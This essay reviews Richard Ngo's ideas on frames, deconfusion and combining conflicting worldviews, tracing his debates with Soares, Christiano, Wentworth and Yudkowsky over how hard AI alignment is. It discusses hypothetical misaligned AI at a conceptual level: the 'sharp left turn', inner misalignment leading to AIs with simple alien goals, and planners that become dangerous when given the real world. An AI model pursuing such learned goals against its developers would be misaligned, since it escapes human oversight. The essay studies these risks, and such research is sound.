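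Ngo compares the gap between inventing a theory and recognising that it is correct to the gap between NP and P in computer science. Roughly, P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check quickly. Anyone can check a completed sudoku, for example, but solving a very large one seems to take far longer. Ngo notes that recognition isn't trivial either, since many scientists rejected relativity and evolution. The comparison suggests that invention is hard, but it doesn't support his claim that "search" is the wrong word for it, because somebody solving a sudoku is searching a well-defined space.

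### Deconfusion

Building new frames has a lot in common with deconfusion, though Ngo's essay doesn't mention the term. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI alignment nonprofit. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, defined it as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Abram Demski (2021) notes in *Deconfusion* that the word can refer either to this branch of alignment research or to similar work on any subject.

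Soares's first example is infinity. When he was ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides, which would give 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By 20 he understood infinity better than they had, although he was a worse mathematician, because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others developed later. Cantor compared infinite collections by pairing off their members. Each whole number pairs with its double, so there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. Cantor's method was an ontological shift in Ngo's sense because it changed what "as many as" means for infinite collections.

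Soares thinks alignment researchers are still confused about their basic concepts. For example, some alignment problems seem to arise only when a system reasons about the real world. AlphaGo reasons only about a Go board, which is one reason nobody needs to worry about it taking over the world. But Soares can't say exactly what reasoning about the real world means, or why it should include a hunter-gatherer's confused thoughts about a forest full of spirits but not reasoning about a chessboard.

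Ngo and Soares both want better concepts before they look for answers, but they differ over how exact the concepts need to become. Soares stresses formalisation. Michael Faraday recorded his intuitions about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed them in three lines of mathematics, which other researchers could then build on. Ngo expects many useful concepts to be hard to formalise. Soares takes his main historical examples from mathematics and physics, which are among the few subjects where Ngo thinks exact truth may be attainable. It is an open question whether "optimisation" is more like infinity, which mathematicians could define, or more like "healthy", which doctors use well without an exact definition.

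### Insights and productive mistakes

Ngo had applied similar ideas to alignment a year before he started the sequence. In *Intuitions about solving hard problems*, Ngo (2022) proposed that anyone who has made a major breakthrough should be able to explain the key insight in an intuitively compelling way. Listeners needn't believe it solves the problem, but they should easily see that it would be a big insight if true. Einstein's claim that gravity is equivalent to acceleration passes this test. Ngo admitted some likely exceptions, such as Turing machines, which could have looked like a complicated mess before Turing proved anything with them.

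He then applied the test to the leading alignment proposals. In one, Stuart Russell argued that an AI uncertain about what people want will accept correction. In another, Evan Hubinger argued that short-sighted systems can be capable without any incentive for long-term misbehaviour. Ngo objected that a system can't act competently over long periods without some long-term thinking. He judged that none of the proposals would solve the hard version of the problem, and asked researchers to state which part of a proposal was meant to address the hard part.

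Ngo connects this to frames in a footnote. He had asked Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), about ARC's plan to get an AI to report what it knows. The plan depends on matching the AI's concepts to human ones, and Christiano's main response was that this might be easy. Ngo was very sceptical because he considers generating and merging ontologies the hardest part of human thinking. He compares it to philosophy or paradigm-breaking research, so he expects that providing a training signal for it will be especially hard.

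Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, thought the test was too strict. He predicted that almost every great scientific solution depended on an earlier step that didn't look like the right type of idea. Many such steps were wrong, and scientists discarded them after using them to make progress. Galileo redefined rest and motion to fit a moving Earth, which at the time would have looked like changing the rules. Shimi thought that anyone who used only Ngo's test would eliminate the productive mistakes that lead to breakthroughs.

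Ngo welcomed the objection. He said he mainly wanted to distinguish people who think they have an insight big enough to solve alignment from people who have made little progress and are pursuing the best direction they can find. He would be pretty happy if everyone answered that they had meant the latter all along, because newcomers would no longer spend ages looking for an insight that wasn't there. This is a sensible rule for describing research, but using it to choose research conflicts with what he wrote a year later. If new frames often look absurd while people are developing them, a test of how compelling they sound will reject some good ones.

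Eric Drexler, whose proposal Ngo had also criticised, objected that alignment is engineering rather than science. He said engineers achieved spaceflight by improving and combining many components, without any special insight. MIRI uses rockets to argue the opposite. Soares cites a story by Yudkowsky in which people try to reach the Moon before anyone understands Newtonian mechanics or calculus. Spaceflight could be an engineering problem because Newton had already supplied the concepts, so the example can't show whether alignment researchers have the concepts they need. Opinion was still divided in late 2025. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger thought it very possible that alignment was about as hard as the Apollo programme. He was somewhat sceptical that it was as hard as proving whether P equals NP, but thought it could be close.

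Ngo doesn't welcome every new frame. In March 2024 he complained that shard theory was not a theory or even a hypothesis. Its supporters say that training gives an AI many small drives, or shards, each active in particular situations. In one example, a baby that has enjoyed juice develops a shard that favours plans leading to juice. Ngo thought this mostly restated the default view among machine learning researchers that neural networks are sets of heuristics. He wanted to know how these simple parts combine into an agent that pursues goals consistently, and thought the supporters were ignoring that question.

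Alex Turner, one of the theory's developers, agreed there was a substantial gap, which he had made some attempts to fill. But he thought "a set of heuristics" suggested many shallow statistical rules, whereas shards interlock and gradually build up intelligence. He also said he had later found evidence of several situation-dependent shards in a network trained to solve mazes. Ngo's own account requires this sort of contact with reality from a new frame, so "not even a hypothesis" seems too harsh.

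### The case for concrete problems

Later in 2022, Soares argued that most alignment researchers weren't working on the central problem, which he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects an AI's abilities to start generalising, perhaps suddenly, far beyond its training, while its alignment fails to keep up. He reviewed current research plans and judged that at least nine of them either assumed the problem away or tried to avoid it. One belonged to an imaginary researcher with intuitions like Ngo's, who planned to train the system carefully and hope for the best. Ngo replied that he gave Soares's view perhaps a 20% chance of being right, and that unexpected ideas are generally ones that nobody has considered yet.

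Christiano disagreed about how research advances. He thought researchers should identify the hardest concrete difficulties they can understand and try to solve them, even if no single solution addresses the whole problem. He also thought they shouldn't become too pessimistic about an approach until they see fairly concretely where it gets stuck. At ARC, he and his colleagues describe a specific way an AI might become more capable, such as running its own internal search for better plans, and ask whether their alignment method would still work. He thought Soares was relying on a rough intuition about the hard part that had hardly been tested against either reality or formal reasoning.

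John Wentworth objected that this assumes finding a faithful concrete version of the problem isn't the hard part. If it is, he argued, people who work only on what they can already state will automatically fail. Christiano replied that by "concrete" he meant being able to give examples of a difficulty and show how it defeats particular approaches, not being able to formalize it. He said that someone who is deeply confused about physics does well to study the simplest phenomenon that confuses them. He compared Soares to a sceptic who tells a cryptographer not to bother fixing a known attack because the real difficulty is that security is hard. Wentworth basically accepted this reply.

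Christiano's method is compatible with much of what Ngo believes. In Kuhn's account, ordinary work on well-defined puzzles turns up the anomalies, so a field that stopped doing such work would have little to build a new frame from. Ngo "totally" agreed with a commenter who hoped that practical engineering would make the problem clearer and insights easier to find. It is harder to decide how much weight to give an intuition, like Soares's, that a whole field has the wrong picture. Christiano said he would take the sharp left turn more seriously if it summed up a series of plausible approaches that had all failed for the same obscure reason. He said the existing approaches all failed in much more basic ways.

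## What should someone do when frames about AI risk conflict?

A newcomer who reads both Soares and Christiano will find that they disagree about where the hard part of alignment lies. Both know far more about AI than she does, but she still has to choose what to work on.

She could develop an inside view, which is her own model of the question, built from arguments and evidence she understands. Or she could defer to people she has reason to trust. After a few months of reading, her own model will probably be poor. But if she defers to two experts, and one puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90% while the other puts it at 10%, the average is 50%, which neither of them believes and which doesn't help her decide what research to do.

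### Averaging beliefs or combining advice

Ngo addressed this problem in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022), where a worldview is roughly what he later called a frame, and can be one person's whole perspective. He contrasts two ways of using several worldviews that one can't merge. In the "epistemic approach", a person averages the worldviews' credences, weighted by how accurate each worldview seems from its track record, and acts on the result. In the "policy approach", the person works out what they should do according to each worldview, then combines these recommendations, weighting them by how useful each worldview's recommendations have been and which decisions matter most according to it.

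Ngo's main example is a student deciding whether to apply to MIT. Under worldview A, she will very likely get in and very likely regret going. Under worldview B, she has almost no chance of getting in but would be very happy there. To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose applying takes 1 unit of effort and commits her to attend if admitted. Under A, she has a 0.9 chance of admission and attending is worth −2. Under B, the chance is 0.05 and attending is worth +10.

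- On A, applying is worth 0.9 × (−2) − 1 = −2.8.
- On B, applying is worth 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5.
- If she averages the chances (0.475) and the values (+4) separately, applying is worth 0.475 × 4 − 1 = +0.9.

So she applies, even though both worldviews imply that she shouldn't. Her good chance of admission comes mostly from A and her happiness from B, but neither worldview predicts both.

A Bayesian would call this a plain mistake in probability, because the chance and the value are linked and averaging them separately ignores the link. If she averages the two final results instead, she gets −1.65 and stays home. Ngo accepts that this avoids the error, but thinks people who defer usually average claim by claim. He also thinks final values are hard to average, because worldviews with different values have no common unit. Open Philanthropy avoids this difficulty by using separate budgets.

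One proposed fix is to rescale each worldview's scores to a common mean and variance. Ngo objects that the result depends on how finely someone lists the options. If a weekend in Paris scores 10 and staying home scores 0, the standard deviation is 5, so the two options are 2 units apart after rescaling. If someone instead lists Paris as four plans, by train or plane, today or tomorrow, each scoring 10, the standard deviation falls to 4 and the gap grows to 2.5. The longer list gives the worldview 25% more influence over the choice.

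A rule can also be accurate without being useful. "Don't believe extreme claims" will be right far more often than it is wrong. But the biggest opportunities tend to come from extreme claims that turn out to be true, so someone who follows the rule could lose more in one or two cases than they gain in all the rest.

### The parliament and the case for modesty

Ngo pictures the policy approach as a parliament. Each worldview is a delegate with votes in proportion to the weight a person gives it. Delegates spread their votes over possible policies, and a policy's chance of being chosen is proportional to its votes. They can also bargain, giving up decisions they care little about for control of those they care about most. This is easy with money. A delegate with half the budget buys what it wants most first, so it usually gets well over half the benefit the whole budget would bring.

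Ngo thinks this approach favours developing one's own inside view. People can rarely apply somebody else's worldview to their own situation in detail, so they get little usable advice from it, whereas they can act consistently on a view they understand. He also worries about groups in which everyone defers to opinions that other people formed by deferring. People who develop their own worldviews give others more to draw on.

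Greg Lewis, whom Ngo cites for the opposing view, defends epistemic modesty for "virtually all" beliefs. The argument for modesty is strong. If nine of ten equally well-informed people with equally good records put some risk at 10% and the tenth puts it at 60%, an outsider would average them and get 15%. The tenth person may feel sure of having the better argument, but so may the other nine, and being the tenth person is not evidence of being right. Ngo grants that, from the outside, many other people's worldviews look just as trustworthy as one's own. He objects that if we were this modest, we would almost never base important decisions on our own opinions, which most people find counterintuitive. Lewis accepts that consequence, which could be correct even though it is counterintuitive.

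Ngo's point about usable advice is better, but a modest person can agree with it. She can bet at 15%, still build her own model, and tell people both numbers so that nobody counts the same opinion twice. Modesty seems right for judging how likely something is, when many people are estimating the same thing, but it is much less useful for choosing a research project. Ngo's argument may even favour deference for a while if she is a beginner who can't yet draw any recommendations from her own worldview.

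### Four objections

One objection Ngo raises to his own proposal is that actions, unlike credences, can't always be averaged, as when the choice is between going left and going right. He replies that real choices seldom have only two options, so there is usually a compromise that achieves most of what matters under each worldview, though he has no formal method for finding it. His reply holds for most of a researcher's decisions, but less well for a company deciding whether to switch on a system that one of its advisers thinks could kill everyone.

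Advice is also harder to grade than predictions. Someone who gets advice about a dozen careers will enter one and never learn how the other eleven would have gone. Ngo accepts that people may have to judge a worldview by its predictions instead, but wants them to treat those predictions as a proxy for the quality of its advice. Whether the predictions were novel and right in direction then matters more than whether they were exactly calibrated, because an overconfident adviser may still rank the options correctly.

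The parliament as described gives a worldview equal influence over everyone who trusts it equally, whatever their talents. But a worldview that favors mathematical research should presumably have more influence over a mathematician than over a campaigner. Ngo suggests imagining that the worldviews bargain before they know which people and which possible world they will end up with. Each could then give up influence where it matters less to that worldview in exchange for influence where it matters more. He leaves the details as an open problem.

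This suggestion makes his last objection worse, because delegates need to understand one another to bargain well, and the approach was meant for people who lack that understanding. Delegates who did understand one another might also make threats or misstate their priorities. Ngo replies that he is asking how to act when our ability to merge worldviews is very limited, and that merging policies may work better than merging beliefs even when delegates can't understand each other's worldviews. People find negotiation intuitive, and he expects the picture of negotiating delegates to help with simple, good-faith bargains over a few decisions.

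This reply works for dividing a budget, since each side can spend its share without understanding the other. It doesn't work when one person trades priorities in her own head, because she has to speak for both delegates and will caricature a view she doesn't understand. She would do better to ask someone who holds that view.

### Ngo and Yudkowsky in 2021

Ngo had been in such a conflict himself in September 2021, before he wrote about worldviews or frames. He and Yudkowsky debated the difficulty of alignment on the chat service Discord, with Soares moderating. Ngo agreed that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs looked very hard, but hoped that AIs would be doing most of the alignment work by the time such systems existed. He thought AIs could become much better than people at understanding the world while being less "agentic", roughly meaning that they would lack large-scale motivations and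 the ability to pursue them for long. He argued that evolution had rewarded humans for seeking power much more than training on mathematics would reward AIs for it, and that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could already do some reasoning without being very agentic.

Yudkowsky replied that difficult tasks share deep problem-solving patterns. Nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but is nowhere near able to drive blue ones. Similarly, he argued, the reasoning people use to prove theorems is close to what they use to chip handaxes and manipulate each other. Anyone who doesn't know what these abilities have in common will overestimate how easy they are to separate. GPT-3 had relied on a huge number of memorised shallow patterns, an approach he doubted would scale to general intelligence.

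Ngo answered that ignorance can also mislead people in the other direction, by making them lump together abilities that merely occur together in humans. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that anything that can see can also hear. They had reasons to expect opposite biases but no way to show which was larger.

Ngo and Yudkowsky made the most progress when they discussed a specific case. Ngo imagined an AI that only writes plans for hypothetical situations and never carries them out. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system could be described and might be somewhat safer. But he said it would be dangerous, without any internal change, if someone gave it the real world as its hypothetical, because the danger lay in the structure of planning.

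In a later document, Ngo argued that memorising patterns and general intelligence lie on a spectrum, since a system that memorises more and more patterns has to start understanding them. He admitted coming to this view after seeing the GPT models, which weakened it as evidence. He expected AIs to surpass humans at theorem-proving, programming and many kinds of science while still lacking full generality. Yudkowsky commented that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends, but not with one designing nanomachinery. Both views allow such a proof, so it would do little to decide between them.

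### Must a deep theory make predictions?

Yudkowsky's argument relied on expected utility theory, in which an agent weighs outcomes by how much it wants them and how likely they are. When Ngo and Yudkowsky next talked, Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky said it predicts, for example, that people who want money will look for ways around a regulation that stops them from making it. Ngo wanted a prediction of something people didn't already know. He said people easily overrate a theory that fits existing data beautifully, and that testing new predictions is about the only reliable protection against this.

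Yudkowsky thought this standard would exclude good theories. Evolutionary psychology specifically predicts that people enjoy orgasms, and the prediction still counts even though everybody already knew it. He argued that natural selection and humans are the only two major examples of general optimisation, and that people who decline to reason from them end up relying on unstated theories. Someone lost in a forest without a map should still guess which way is north, but with less confidence than if they had a map. He also suspected a double standard, because Ngo had just brought up an essay by Christiano on the speed of AI progress without asking what it had predicted.

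Ngo had in mind Yudkowsky's early writing, which stressed recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself more capable. Deep learning then brought rapid progress without it. Yudkowsky said his argument had been correct, but was about what happens once an AI is capable enough. Ngo answered that anyone who forecasts from such an argument also assumes that nothing else will make the argument less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed and said people should learn to state such assumptions aloud.

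Ngo explained in the comments that Yudkowsky should certainly trust his own intuitions, but he was asking what outsiders should believe if they don't have time to absorb them. Outsiders can't tell a precise idea from an evocative metaphor just by hearing that it explains things, and a surprising prediction would help them. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was treating expected utility like Newton's theory of gravity, when it was more like calculus, which people judge by whether it fits the motion of the planets rather than by whether it makes bold predictions.

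John Wentworth then offered a prediction about bacteria, which can often turn substance A into B and B back into A, but waste energy if they do both at once. If bacteria use resources efficiently, he said, it should be possible to give every substance a value such that cells suppress any reaction that turns more value into less. He hadn't seen experiments on this, and said that an unexplained exception would count heavily against the theory. Ngo called it a very useful example.

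Ngo's request for successful predictions was reasonable for someone deciding how far to defer to Yudkowsky. But a lack of such predictions only lowers confidence in Yudkowsky's theory. It gives no positive reason to expect that AI will be safe, and Yudkowsky was right to resist treating it as one.

Ngo and Yudkowsky had trouble even agreeing on a test. In another conversation, they discussed giving a person of well below average intelligence an economics textbook for a month, then comparing that person's answers with GPT-3's. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from textbooks, so a fair test would have the person read a thousand arguments on Reddit. He also thought a model could argue coherently about economics without being any closer to doing science. Ngo said this wasn't unreasonable, but that it made it harder to find tests on which they would predict different results.

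The multiple frames mindset would have required Ngo to reason within Yudkowsky's theory before judging its credentials. He offered to switch from "skeptical-discussion-mode" to "learning-mode", and wrote summaries of both positions for Yudkowsky to correct. The mindset would also have required Yudkowsky to explain Ngo's position in terms Ngo accepted. When Ngo asked him to, Yudkowsky said he wasn't sure he could do it without making a straw man. His task was harder than Ngo's, because Ngo's position was mostly uncertainty over a broad range of possibilities. Despite his own efforts, Ngo said near the end of the second conversation that he hadn't yet changed his mind much, though he expected to shift somewhat after more thought.

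An outsider who combined their advice might still make progress, because they could study how well limits on an AI's memory or attention span hold without first deciding whose probability of catastrophe is right. Ngo imagined an AI that reasons well for a few hours but loses track of its aims after a week, because its training never rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky included limits on a system's attention span among the obvious tactics for reducing danger, though he didn't think they would make the problem safe. He recalled a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) that could handle about 4,000.

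### Frames in Ngo's later arguments about AI

In July 2024 Ngo described, but did not endorse, the version of Yudkowsky's argument for inner misalignment that he wished he had known a few years earlier. Inner misalignment means that an AI learns goals other than the ones its training was meant to instil. The argument was that intelligence involves compressing knowledge, so very intelligent AIs might end up with extremely simple goals, such as filling the universe with some tiny pattern that means nothing to people.

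In the follow-up, *A more systematic case for inner misalignment*, Ngo used frames to answer the objection that an AI might simplify its beliefs while leaving its goals complicated. Linking to his 2023 sequence, he replied that frames contain both, so whatever simplifies the beliefs should affect the goals as well. He also argued that the goals should simplify because an agent with many conflicting goals struggles to act coherently. The essay doesn't conclude that AIs with simple goals are inevitable, and it considers how people, or the AIs themselves, might prevent that outcome.

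A commenter objected that describing a goal more simply need not change it. An AI told to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 may learn to think "pick an even number", but it still wants the same thing. Ngo replied with the example of someone who wants to reach the edge of the Earth and then learns that the Earth is round. That goal no longer makes sense as it stands, so the person will probably adapt it into something simple in the new ontology, such as going into space. Both examples seem right, and the dispute is over which one AI goals will resemble.

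In a short post in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo applied meta-rationality to AI risk. He wrote that many rationalists hold such strong views about AI partly because they are wrong about epistemology. There is no privileged way to combine a group's opinions into one credence, and he thinks the same is true of one person's different models. He expected that considering more frames would lower a person's probability of doom, since most frames from most disciplines don't predict it.

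One reader replied that most frames don't predict anything about humanity's long-run future, and that making no prediction is very different from assigning a 50% probability. Most disciplines also don't predict that metal will spark in a microwave, but that is no reason to doubt that it will. Elsewhere, Ngo gives a reason to think other disciplines are relevant to AI risk. On his inside view, the principles of agency are the same at every scale, so evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment. Someone who doesn't share that view has less reason to give weight to frames from those fields.

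Joe Collman, another commenter, agreed that people should look for a range of frames. To choose among them, Collman suggested first trying to understand a frame, then asking how much detail the problem has to lose before the frame fits it. Collman found that most frames required dropping so much detail that they revealed little about the overall risk, although economics or physics might well help with smaller parts of the problem. Judging how much detail matters takes an inside view of AI, so people who consult many frames still need to develop one.
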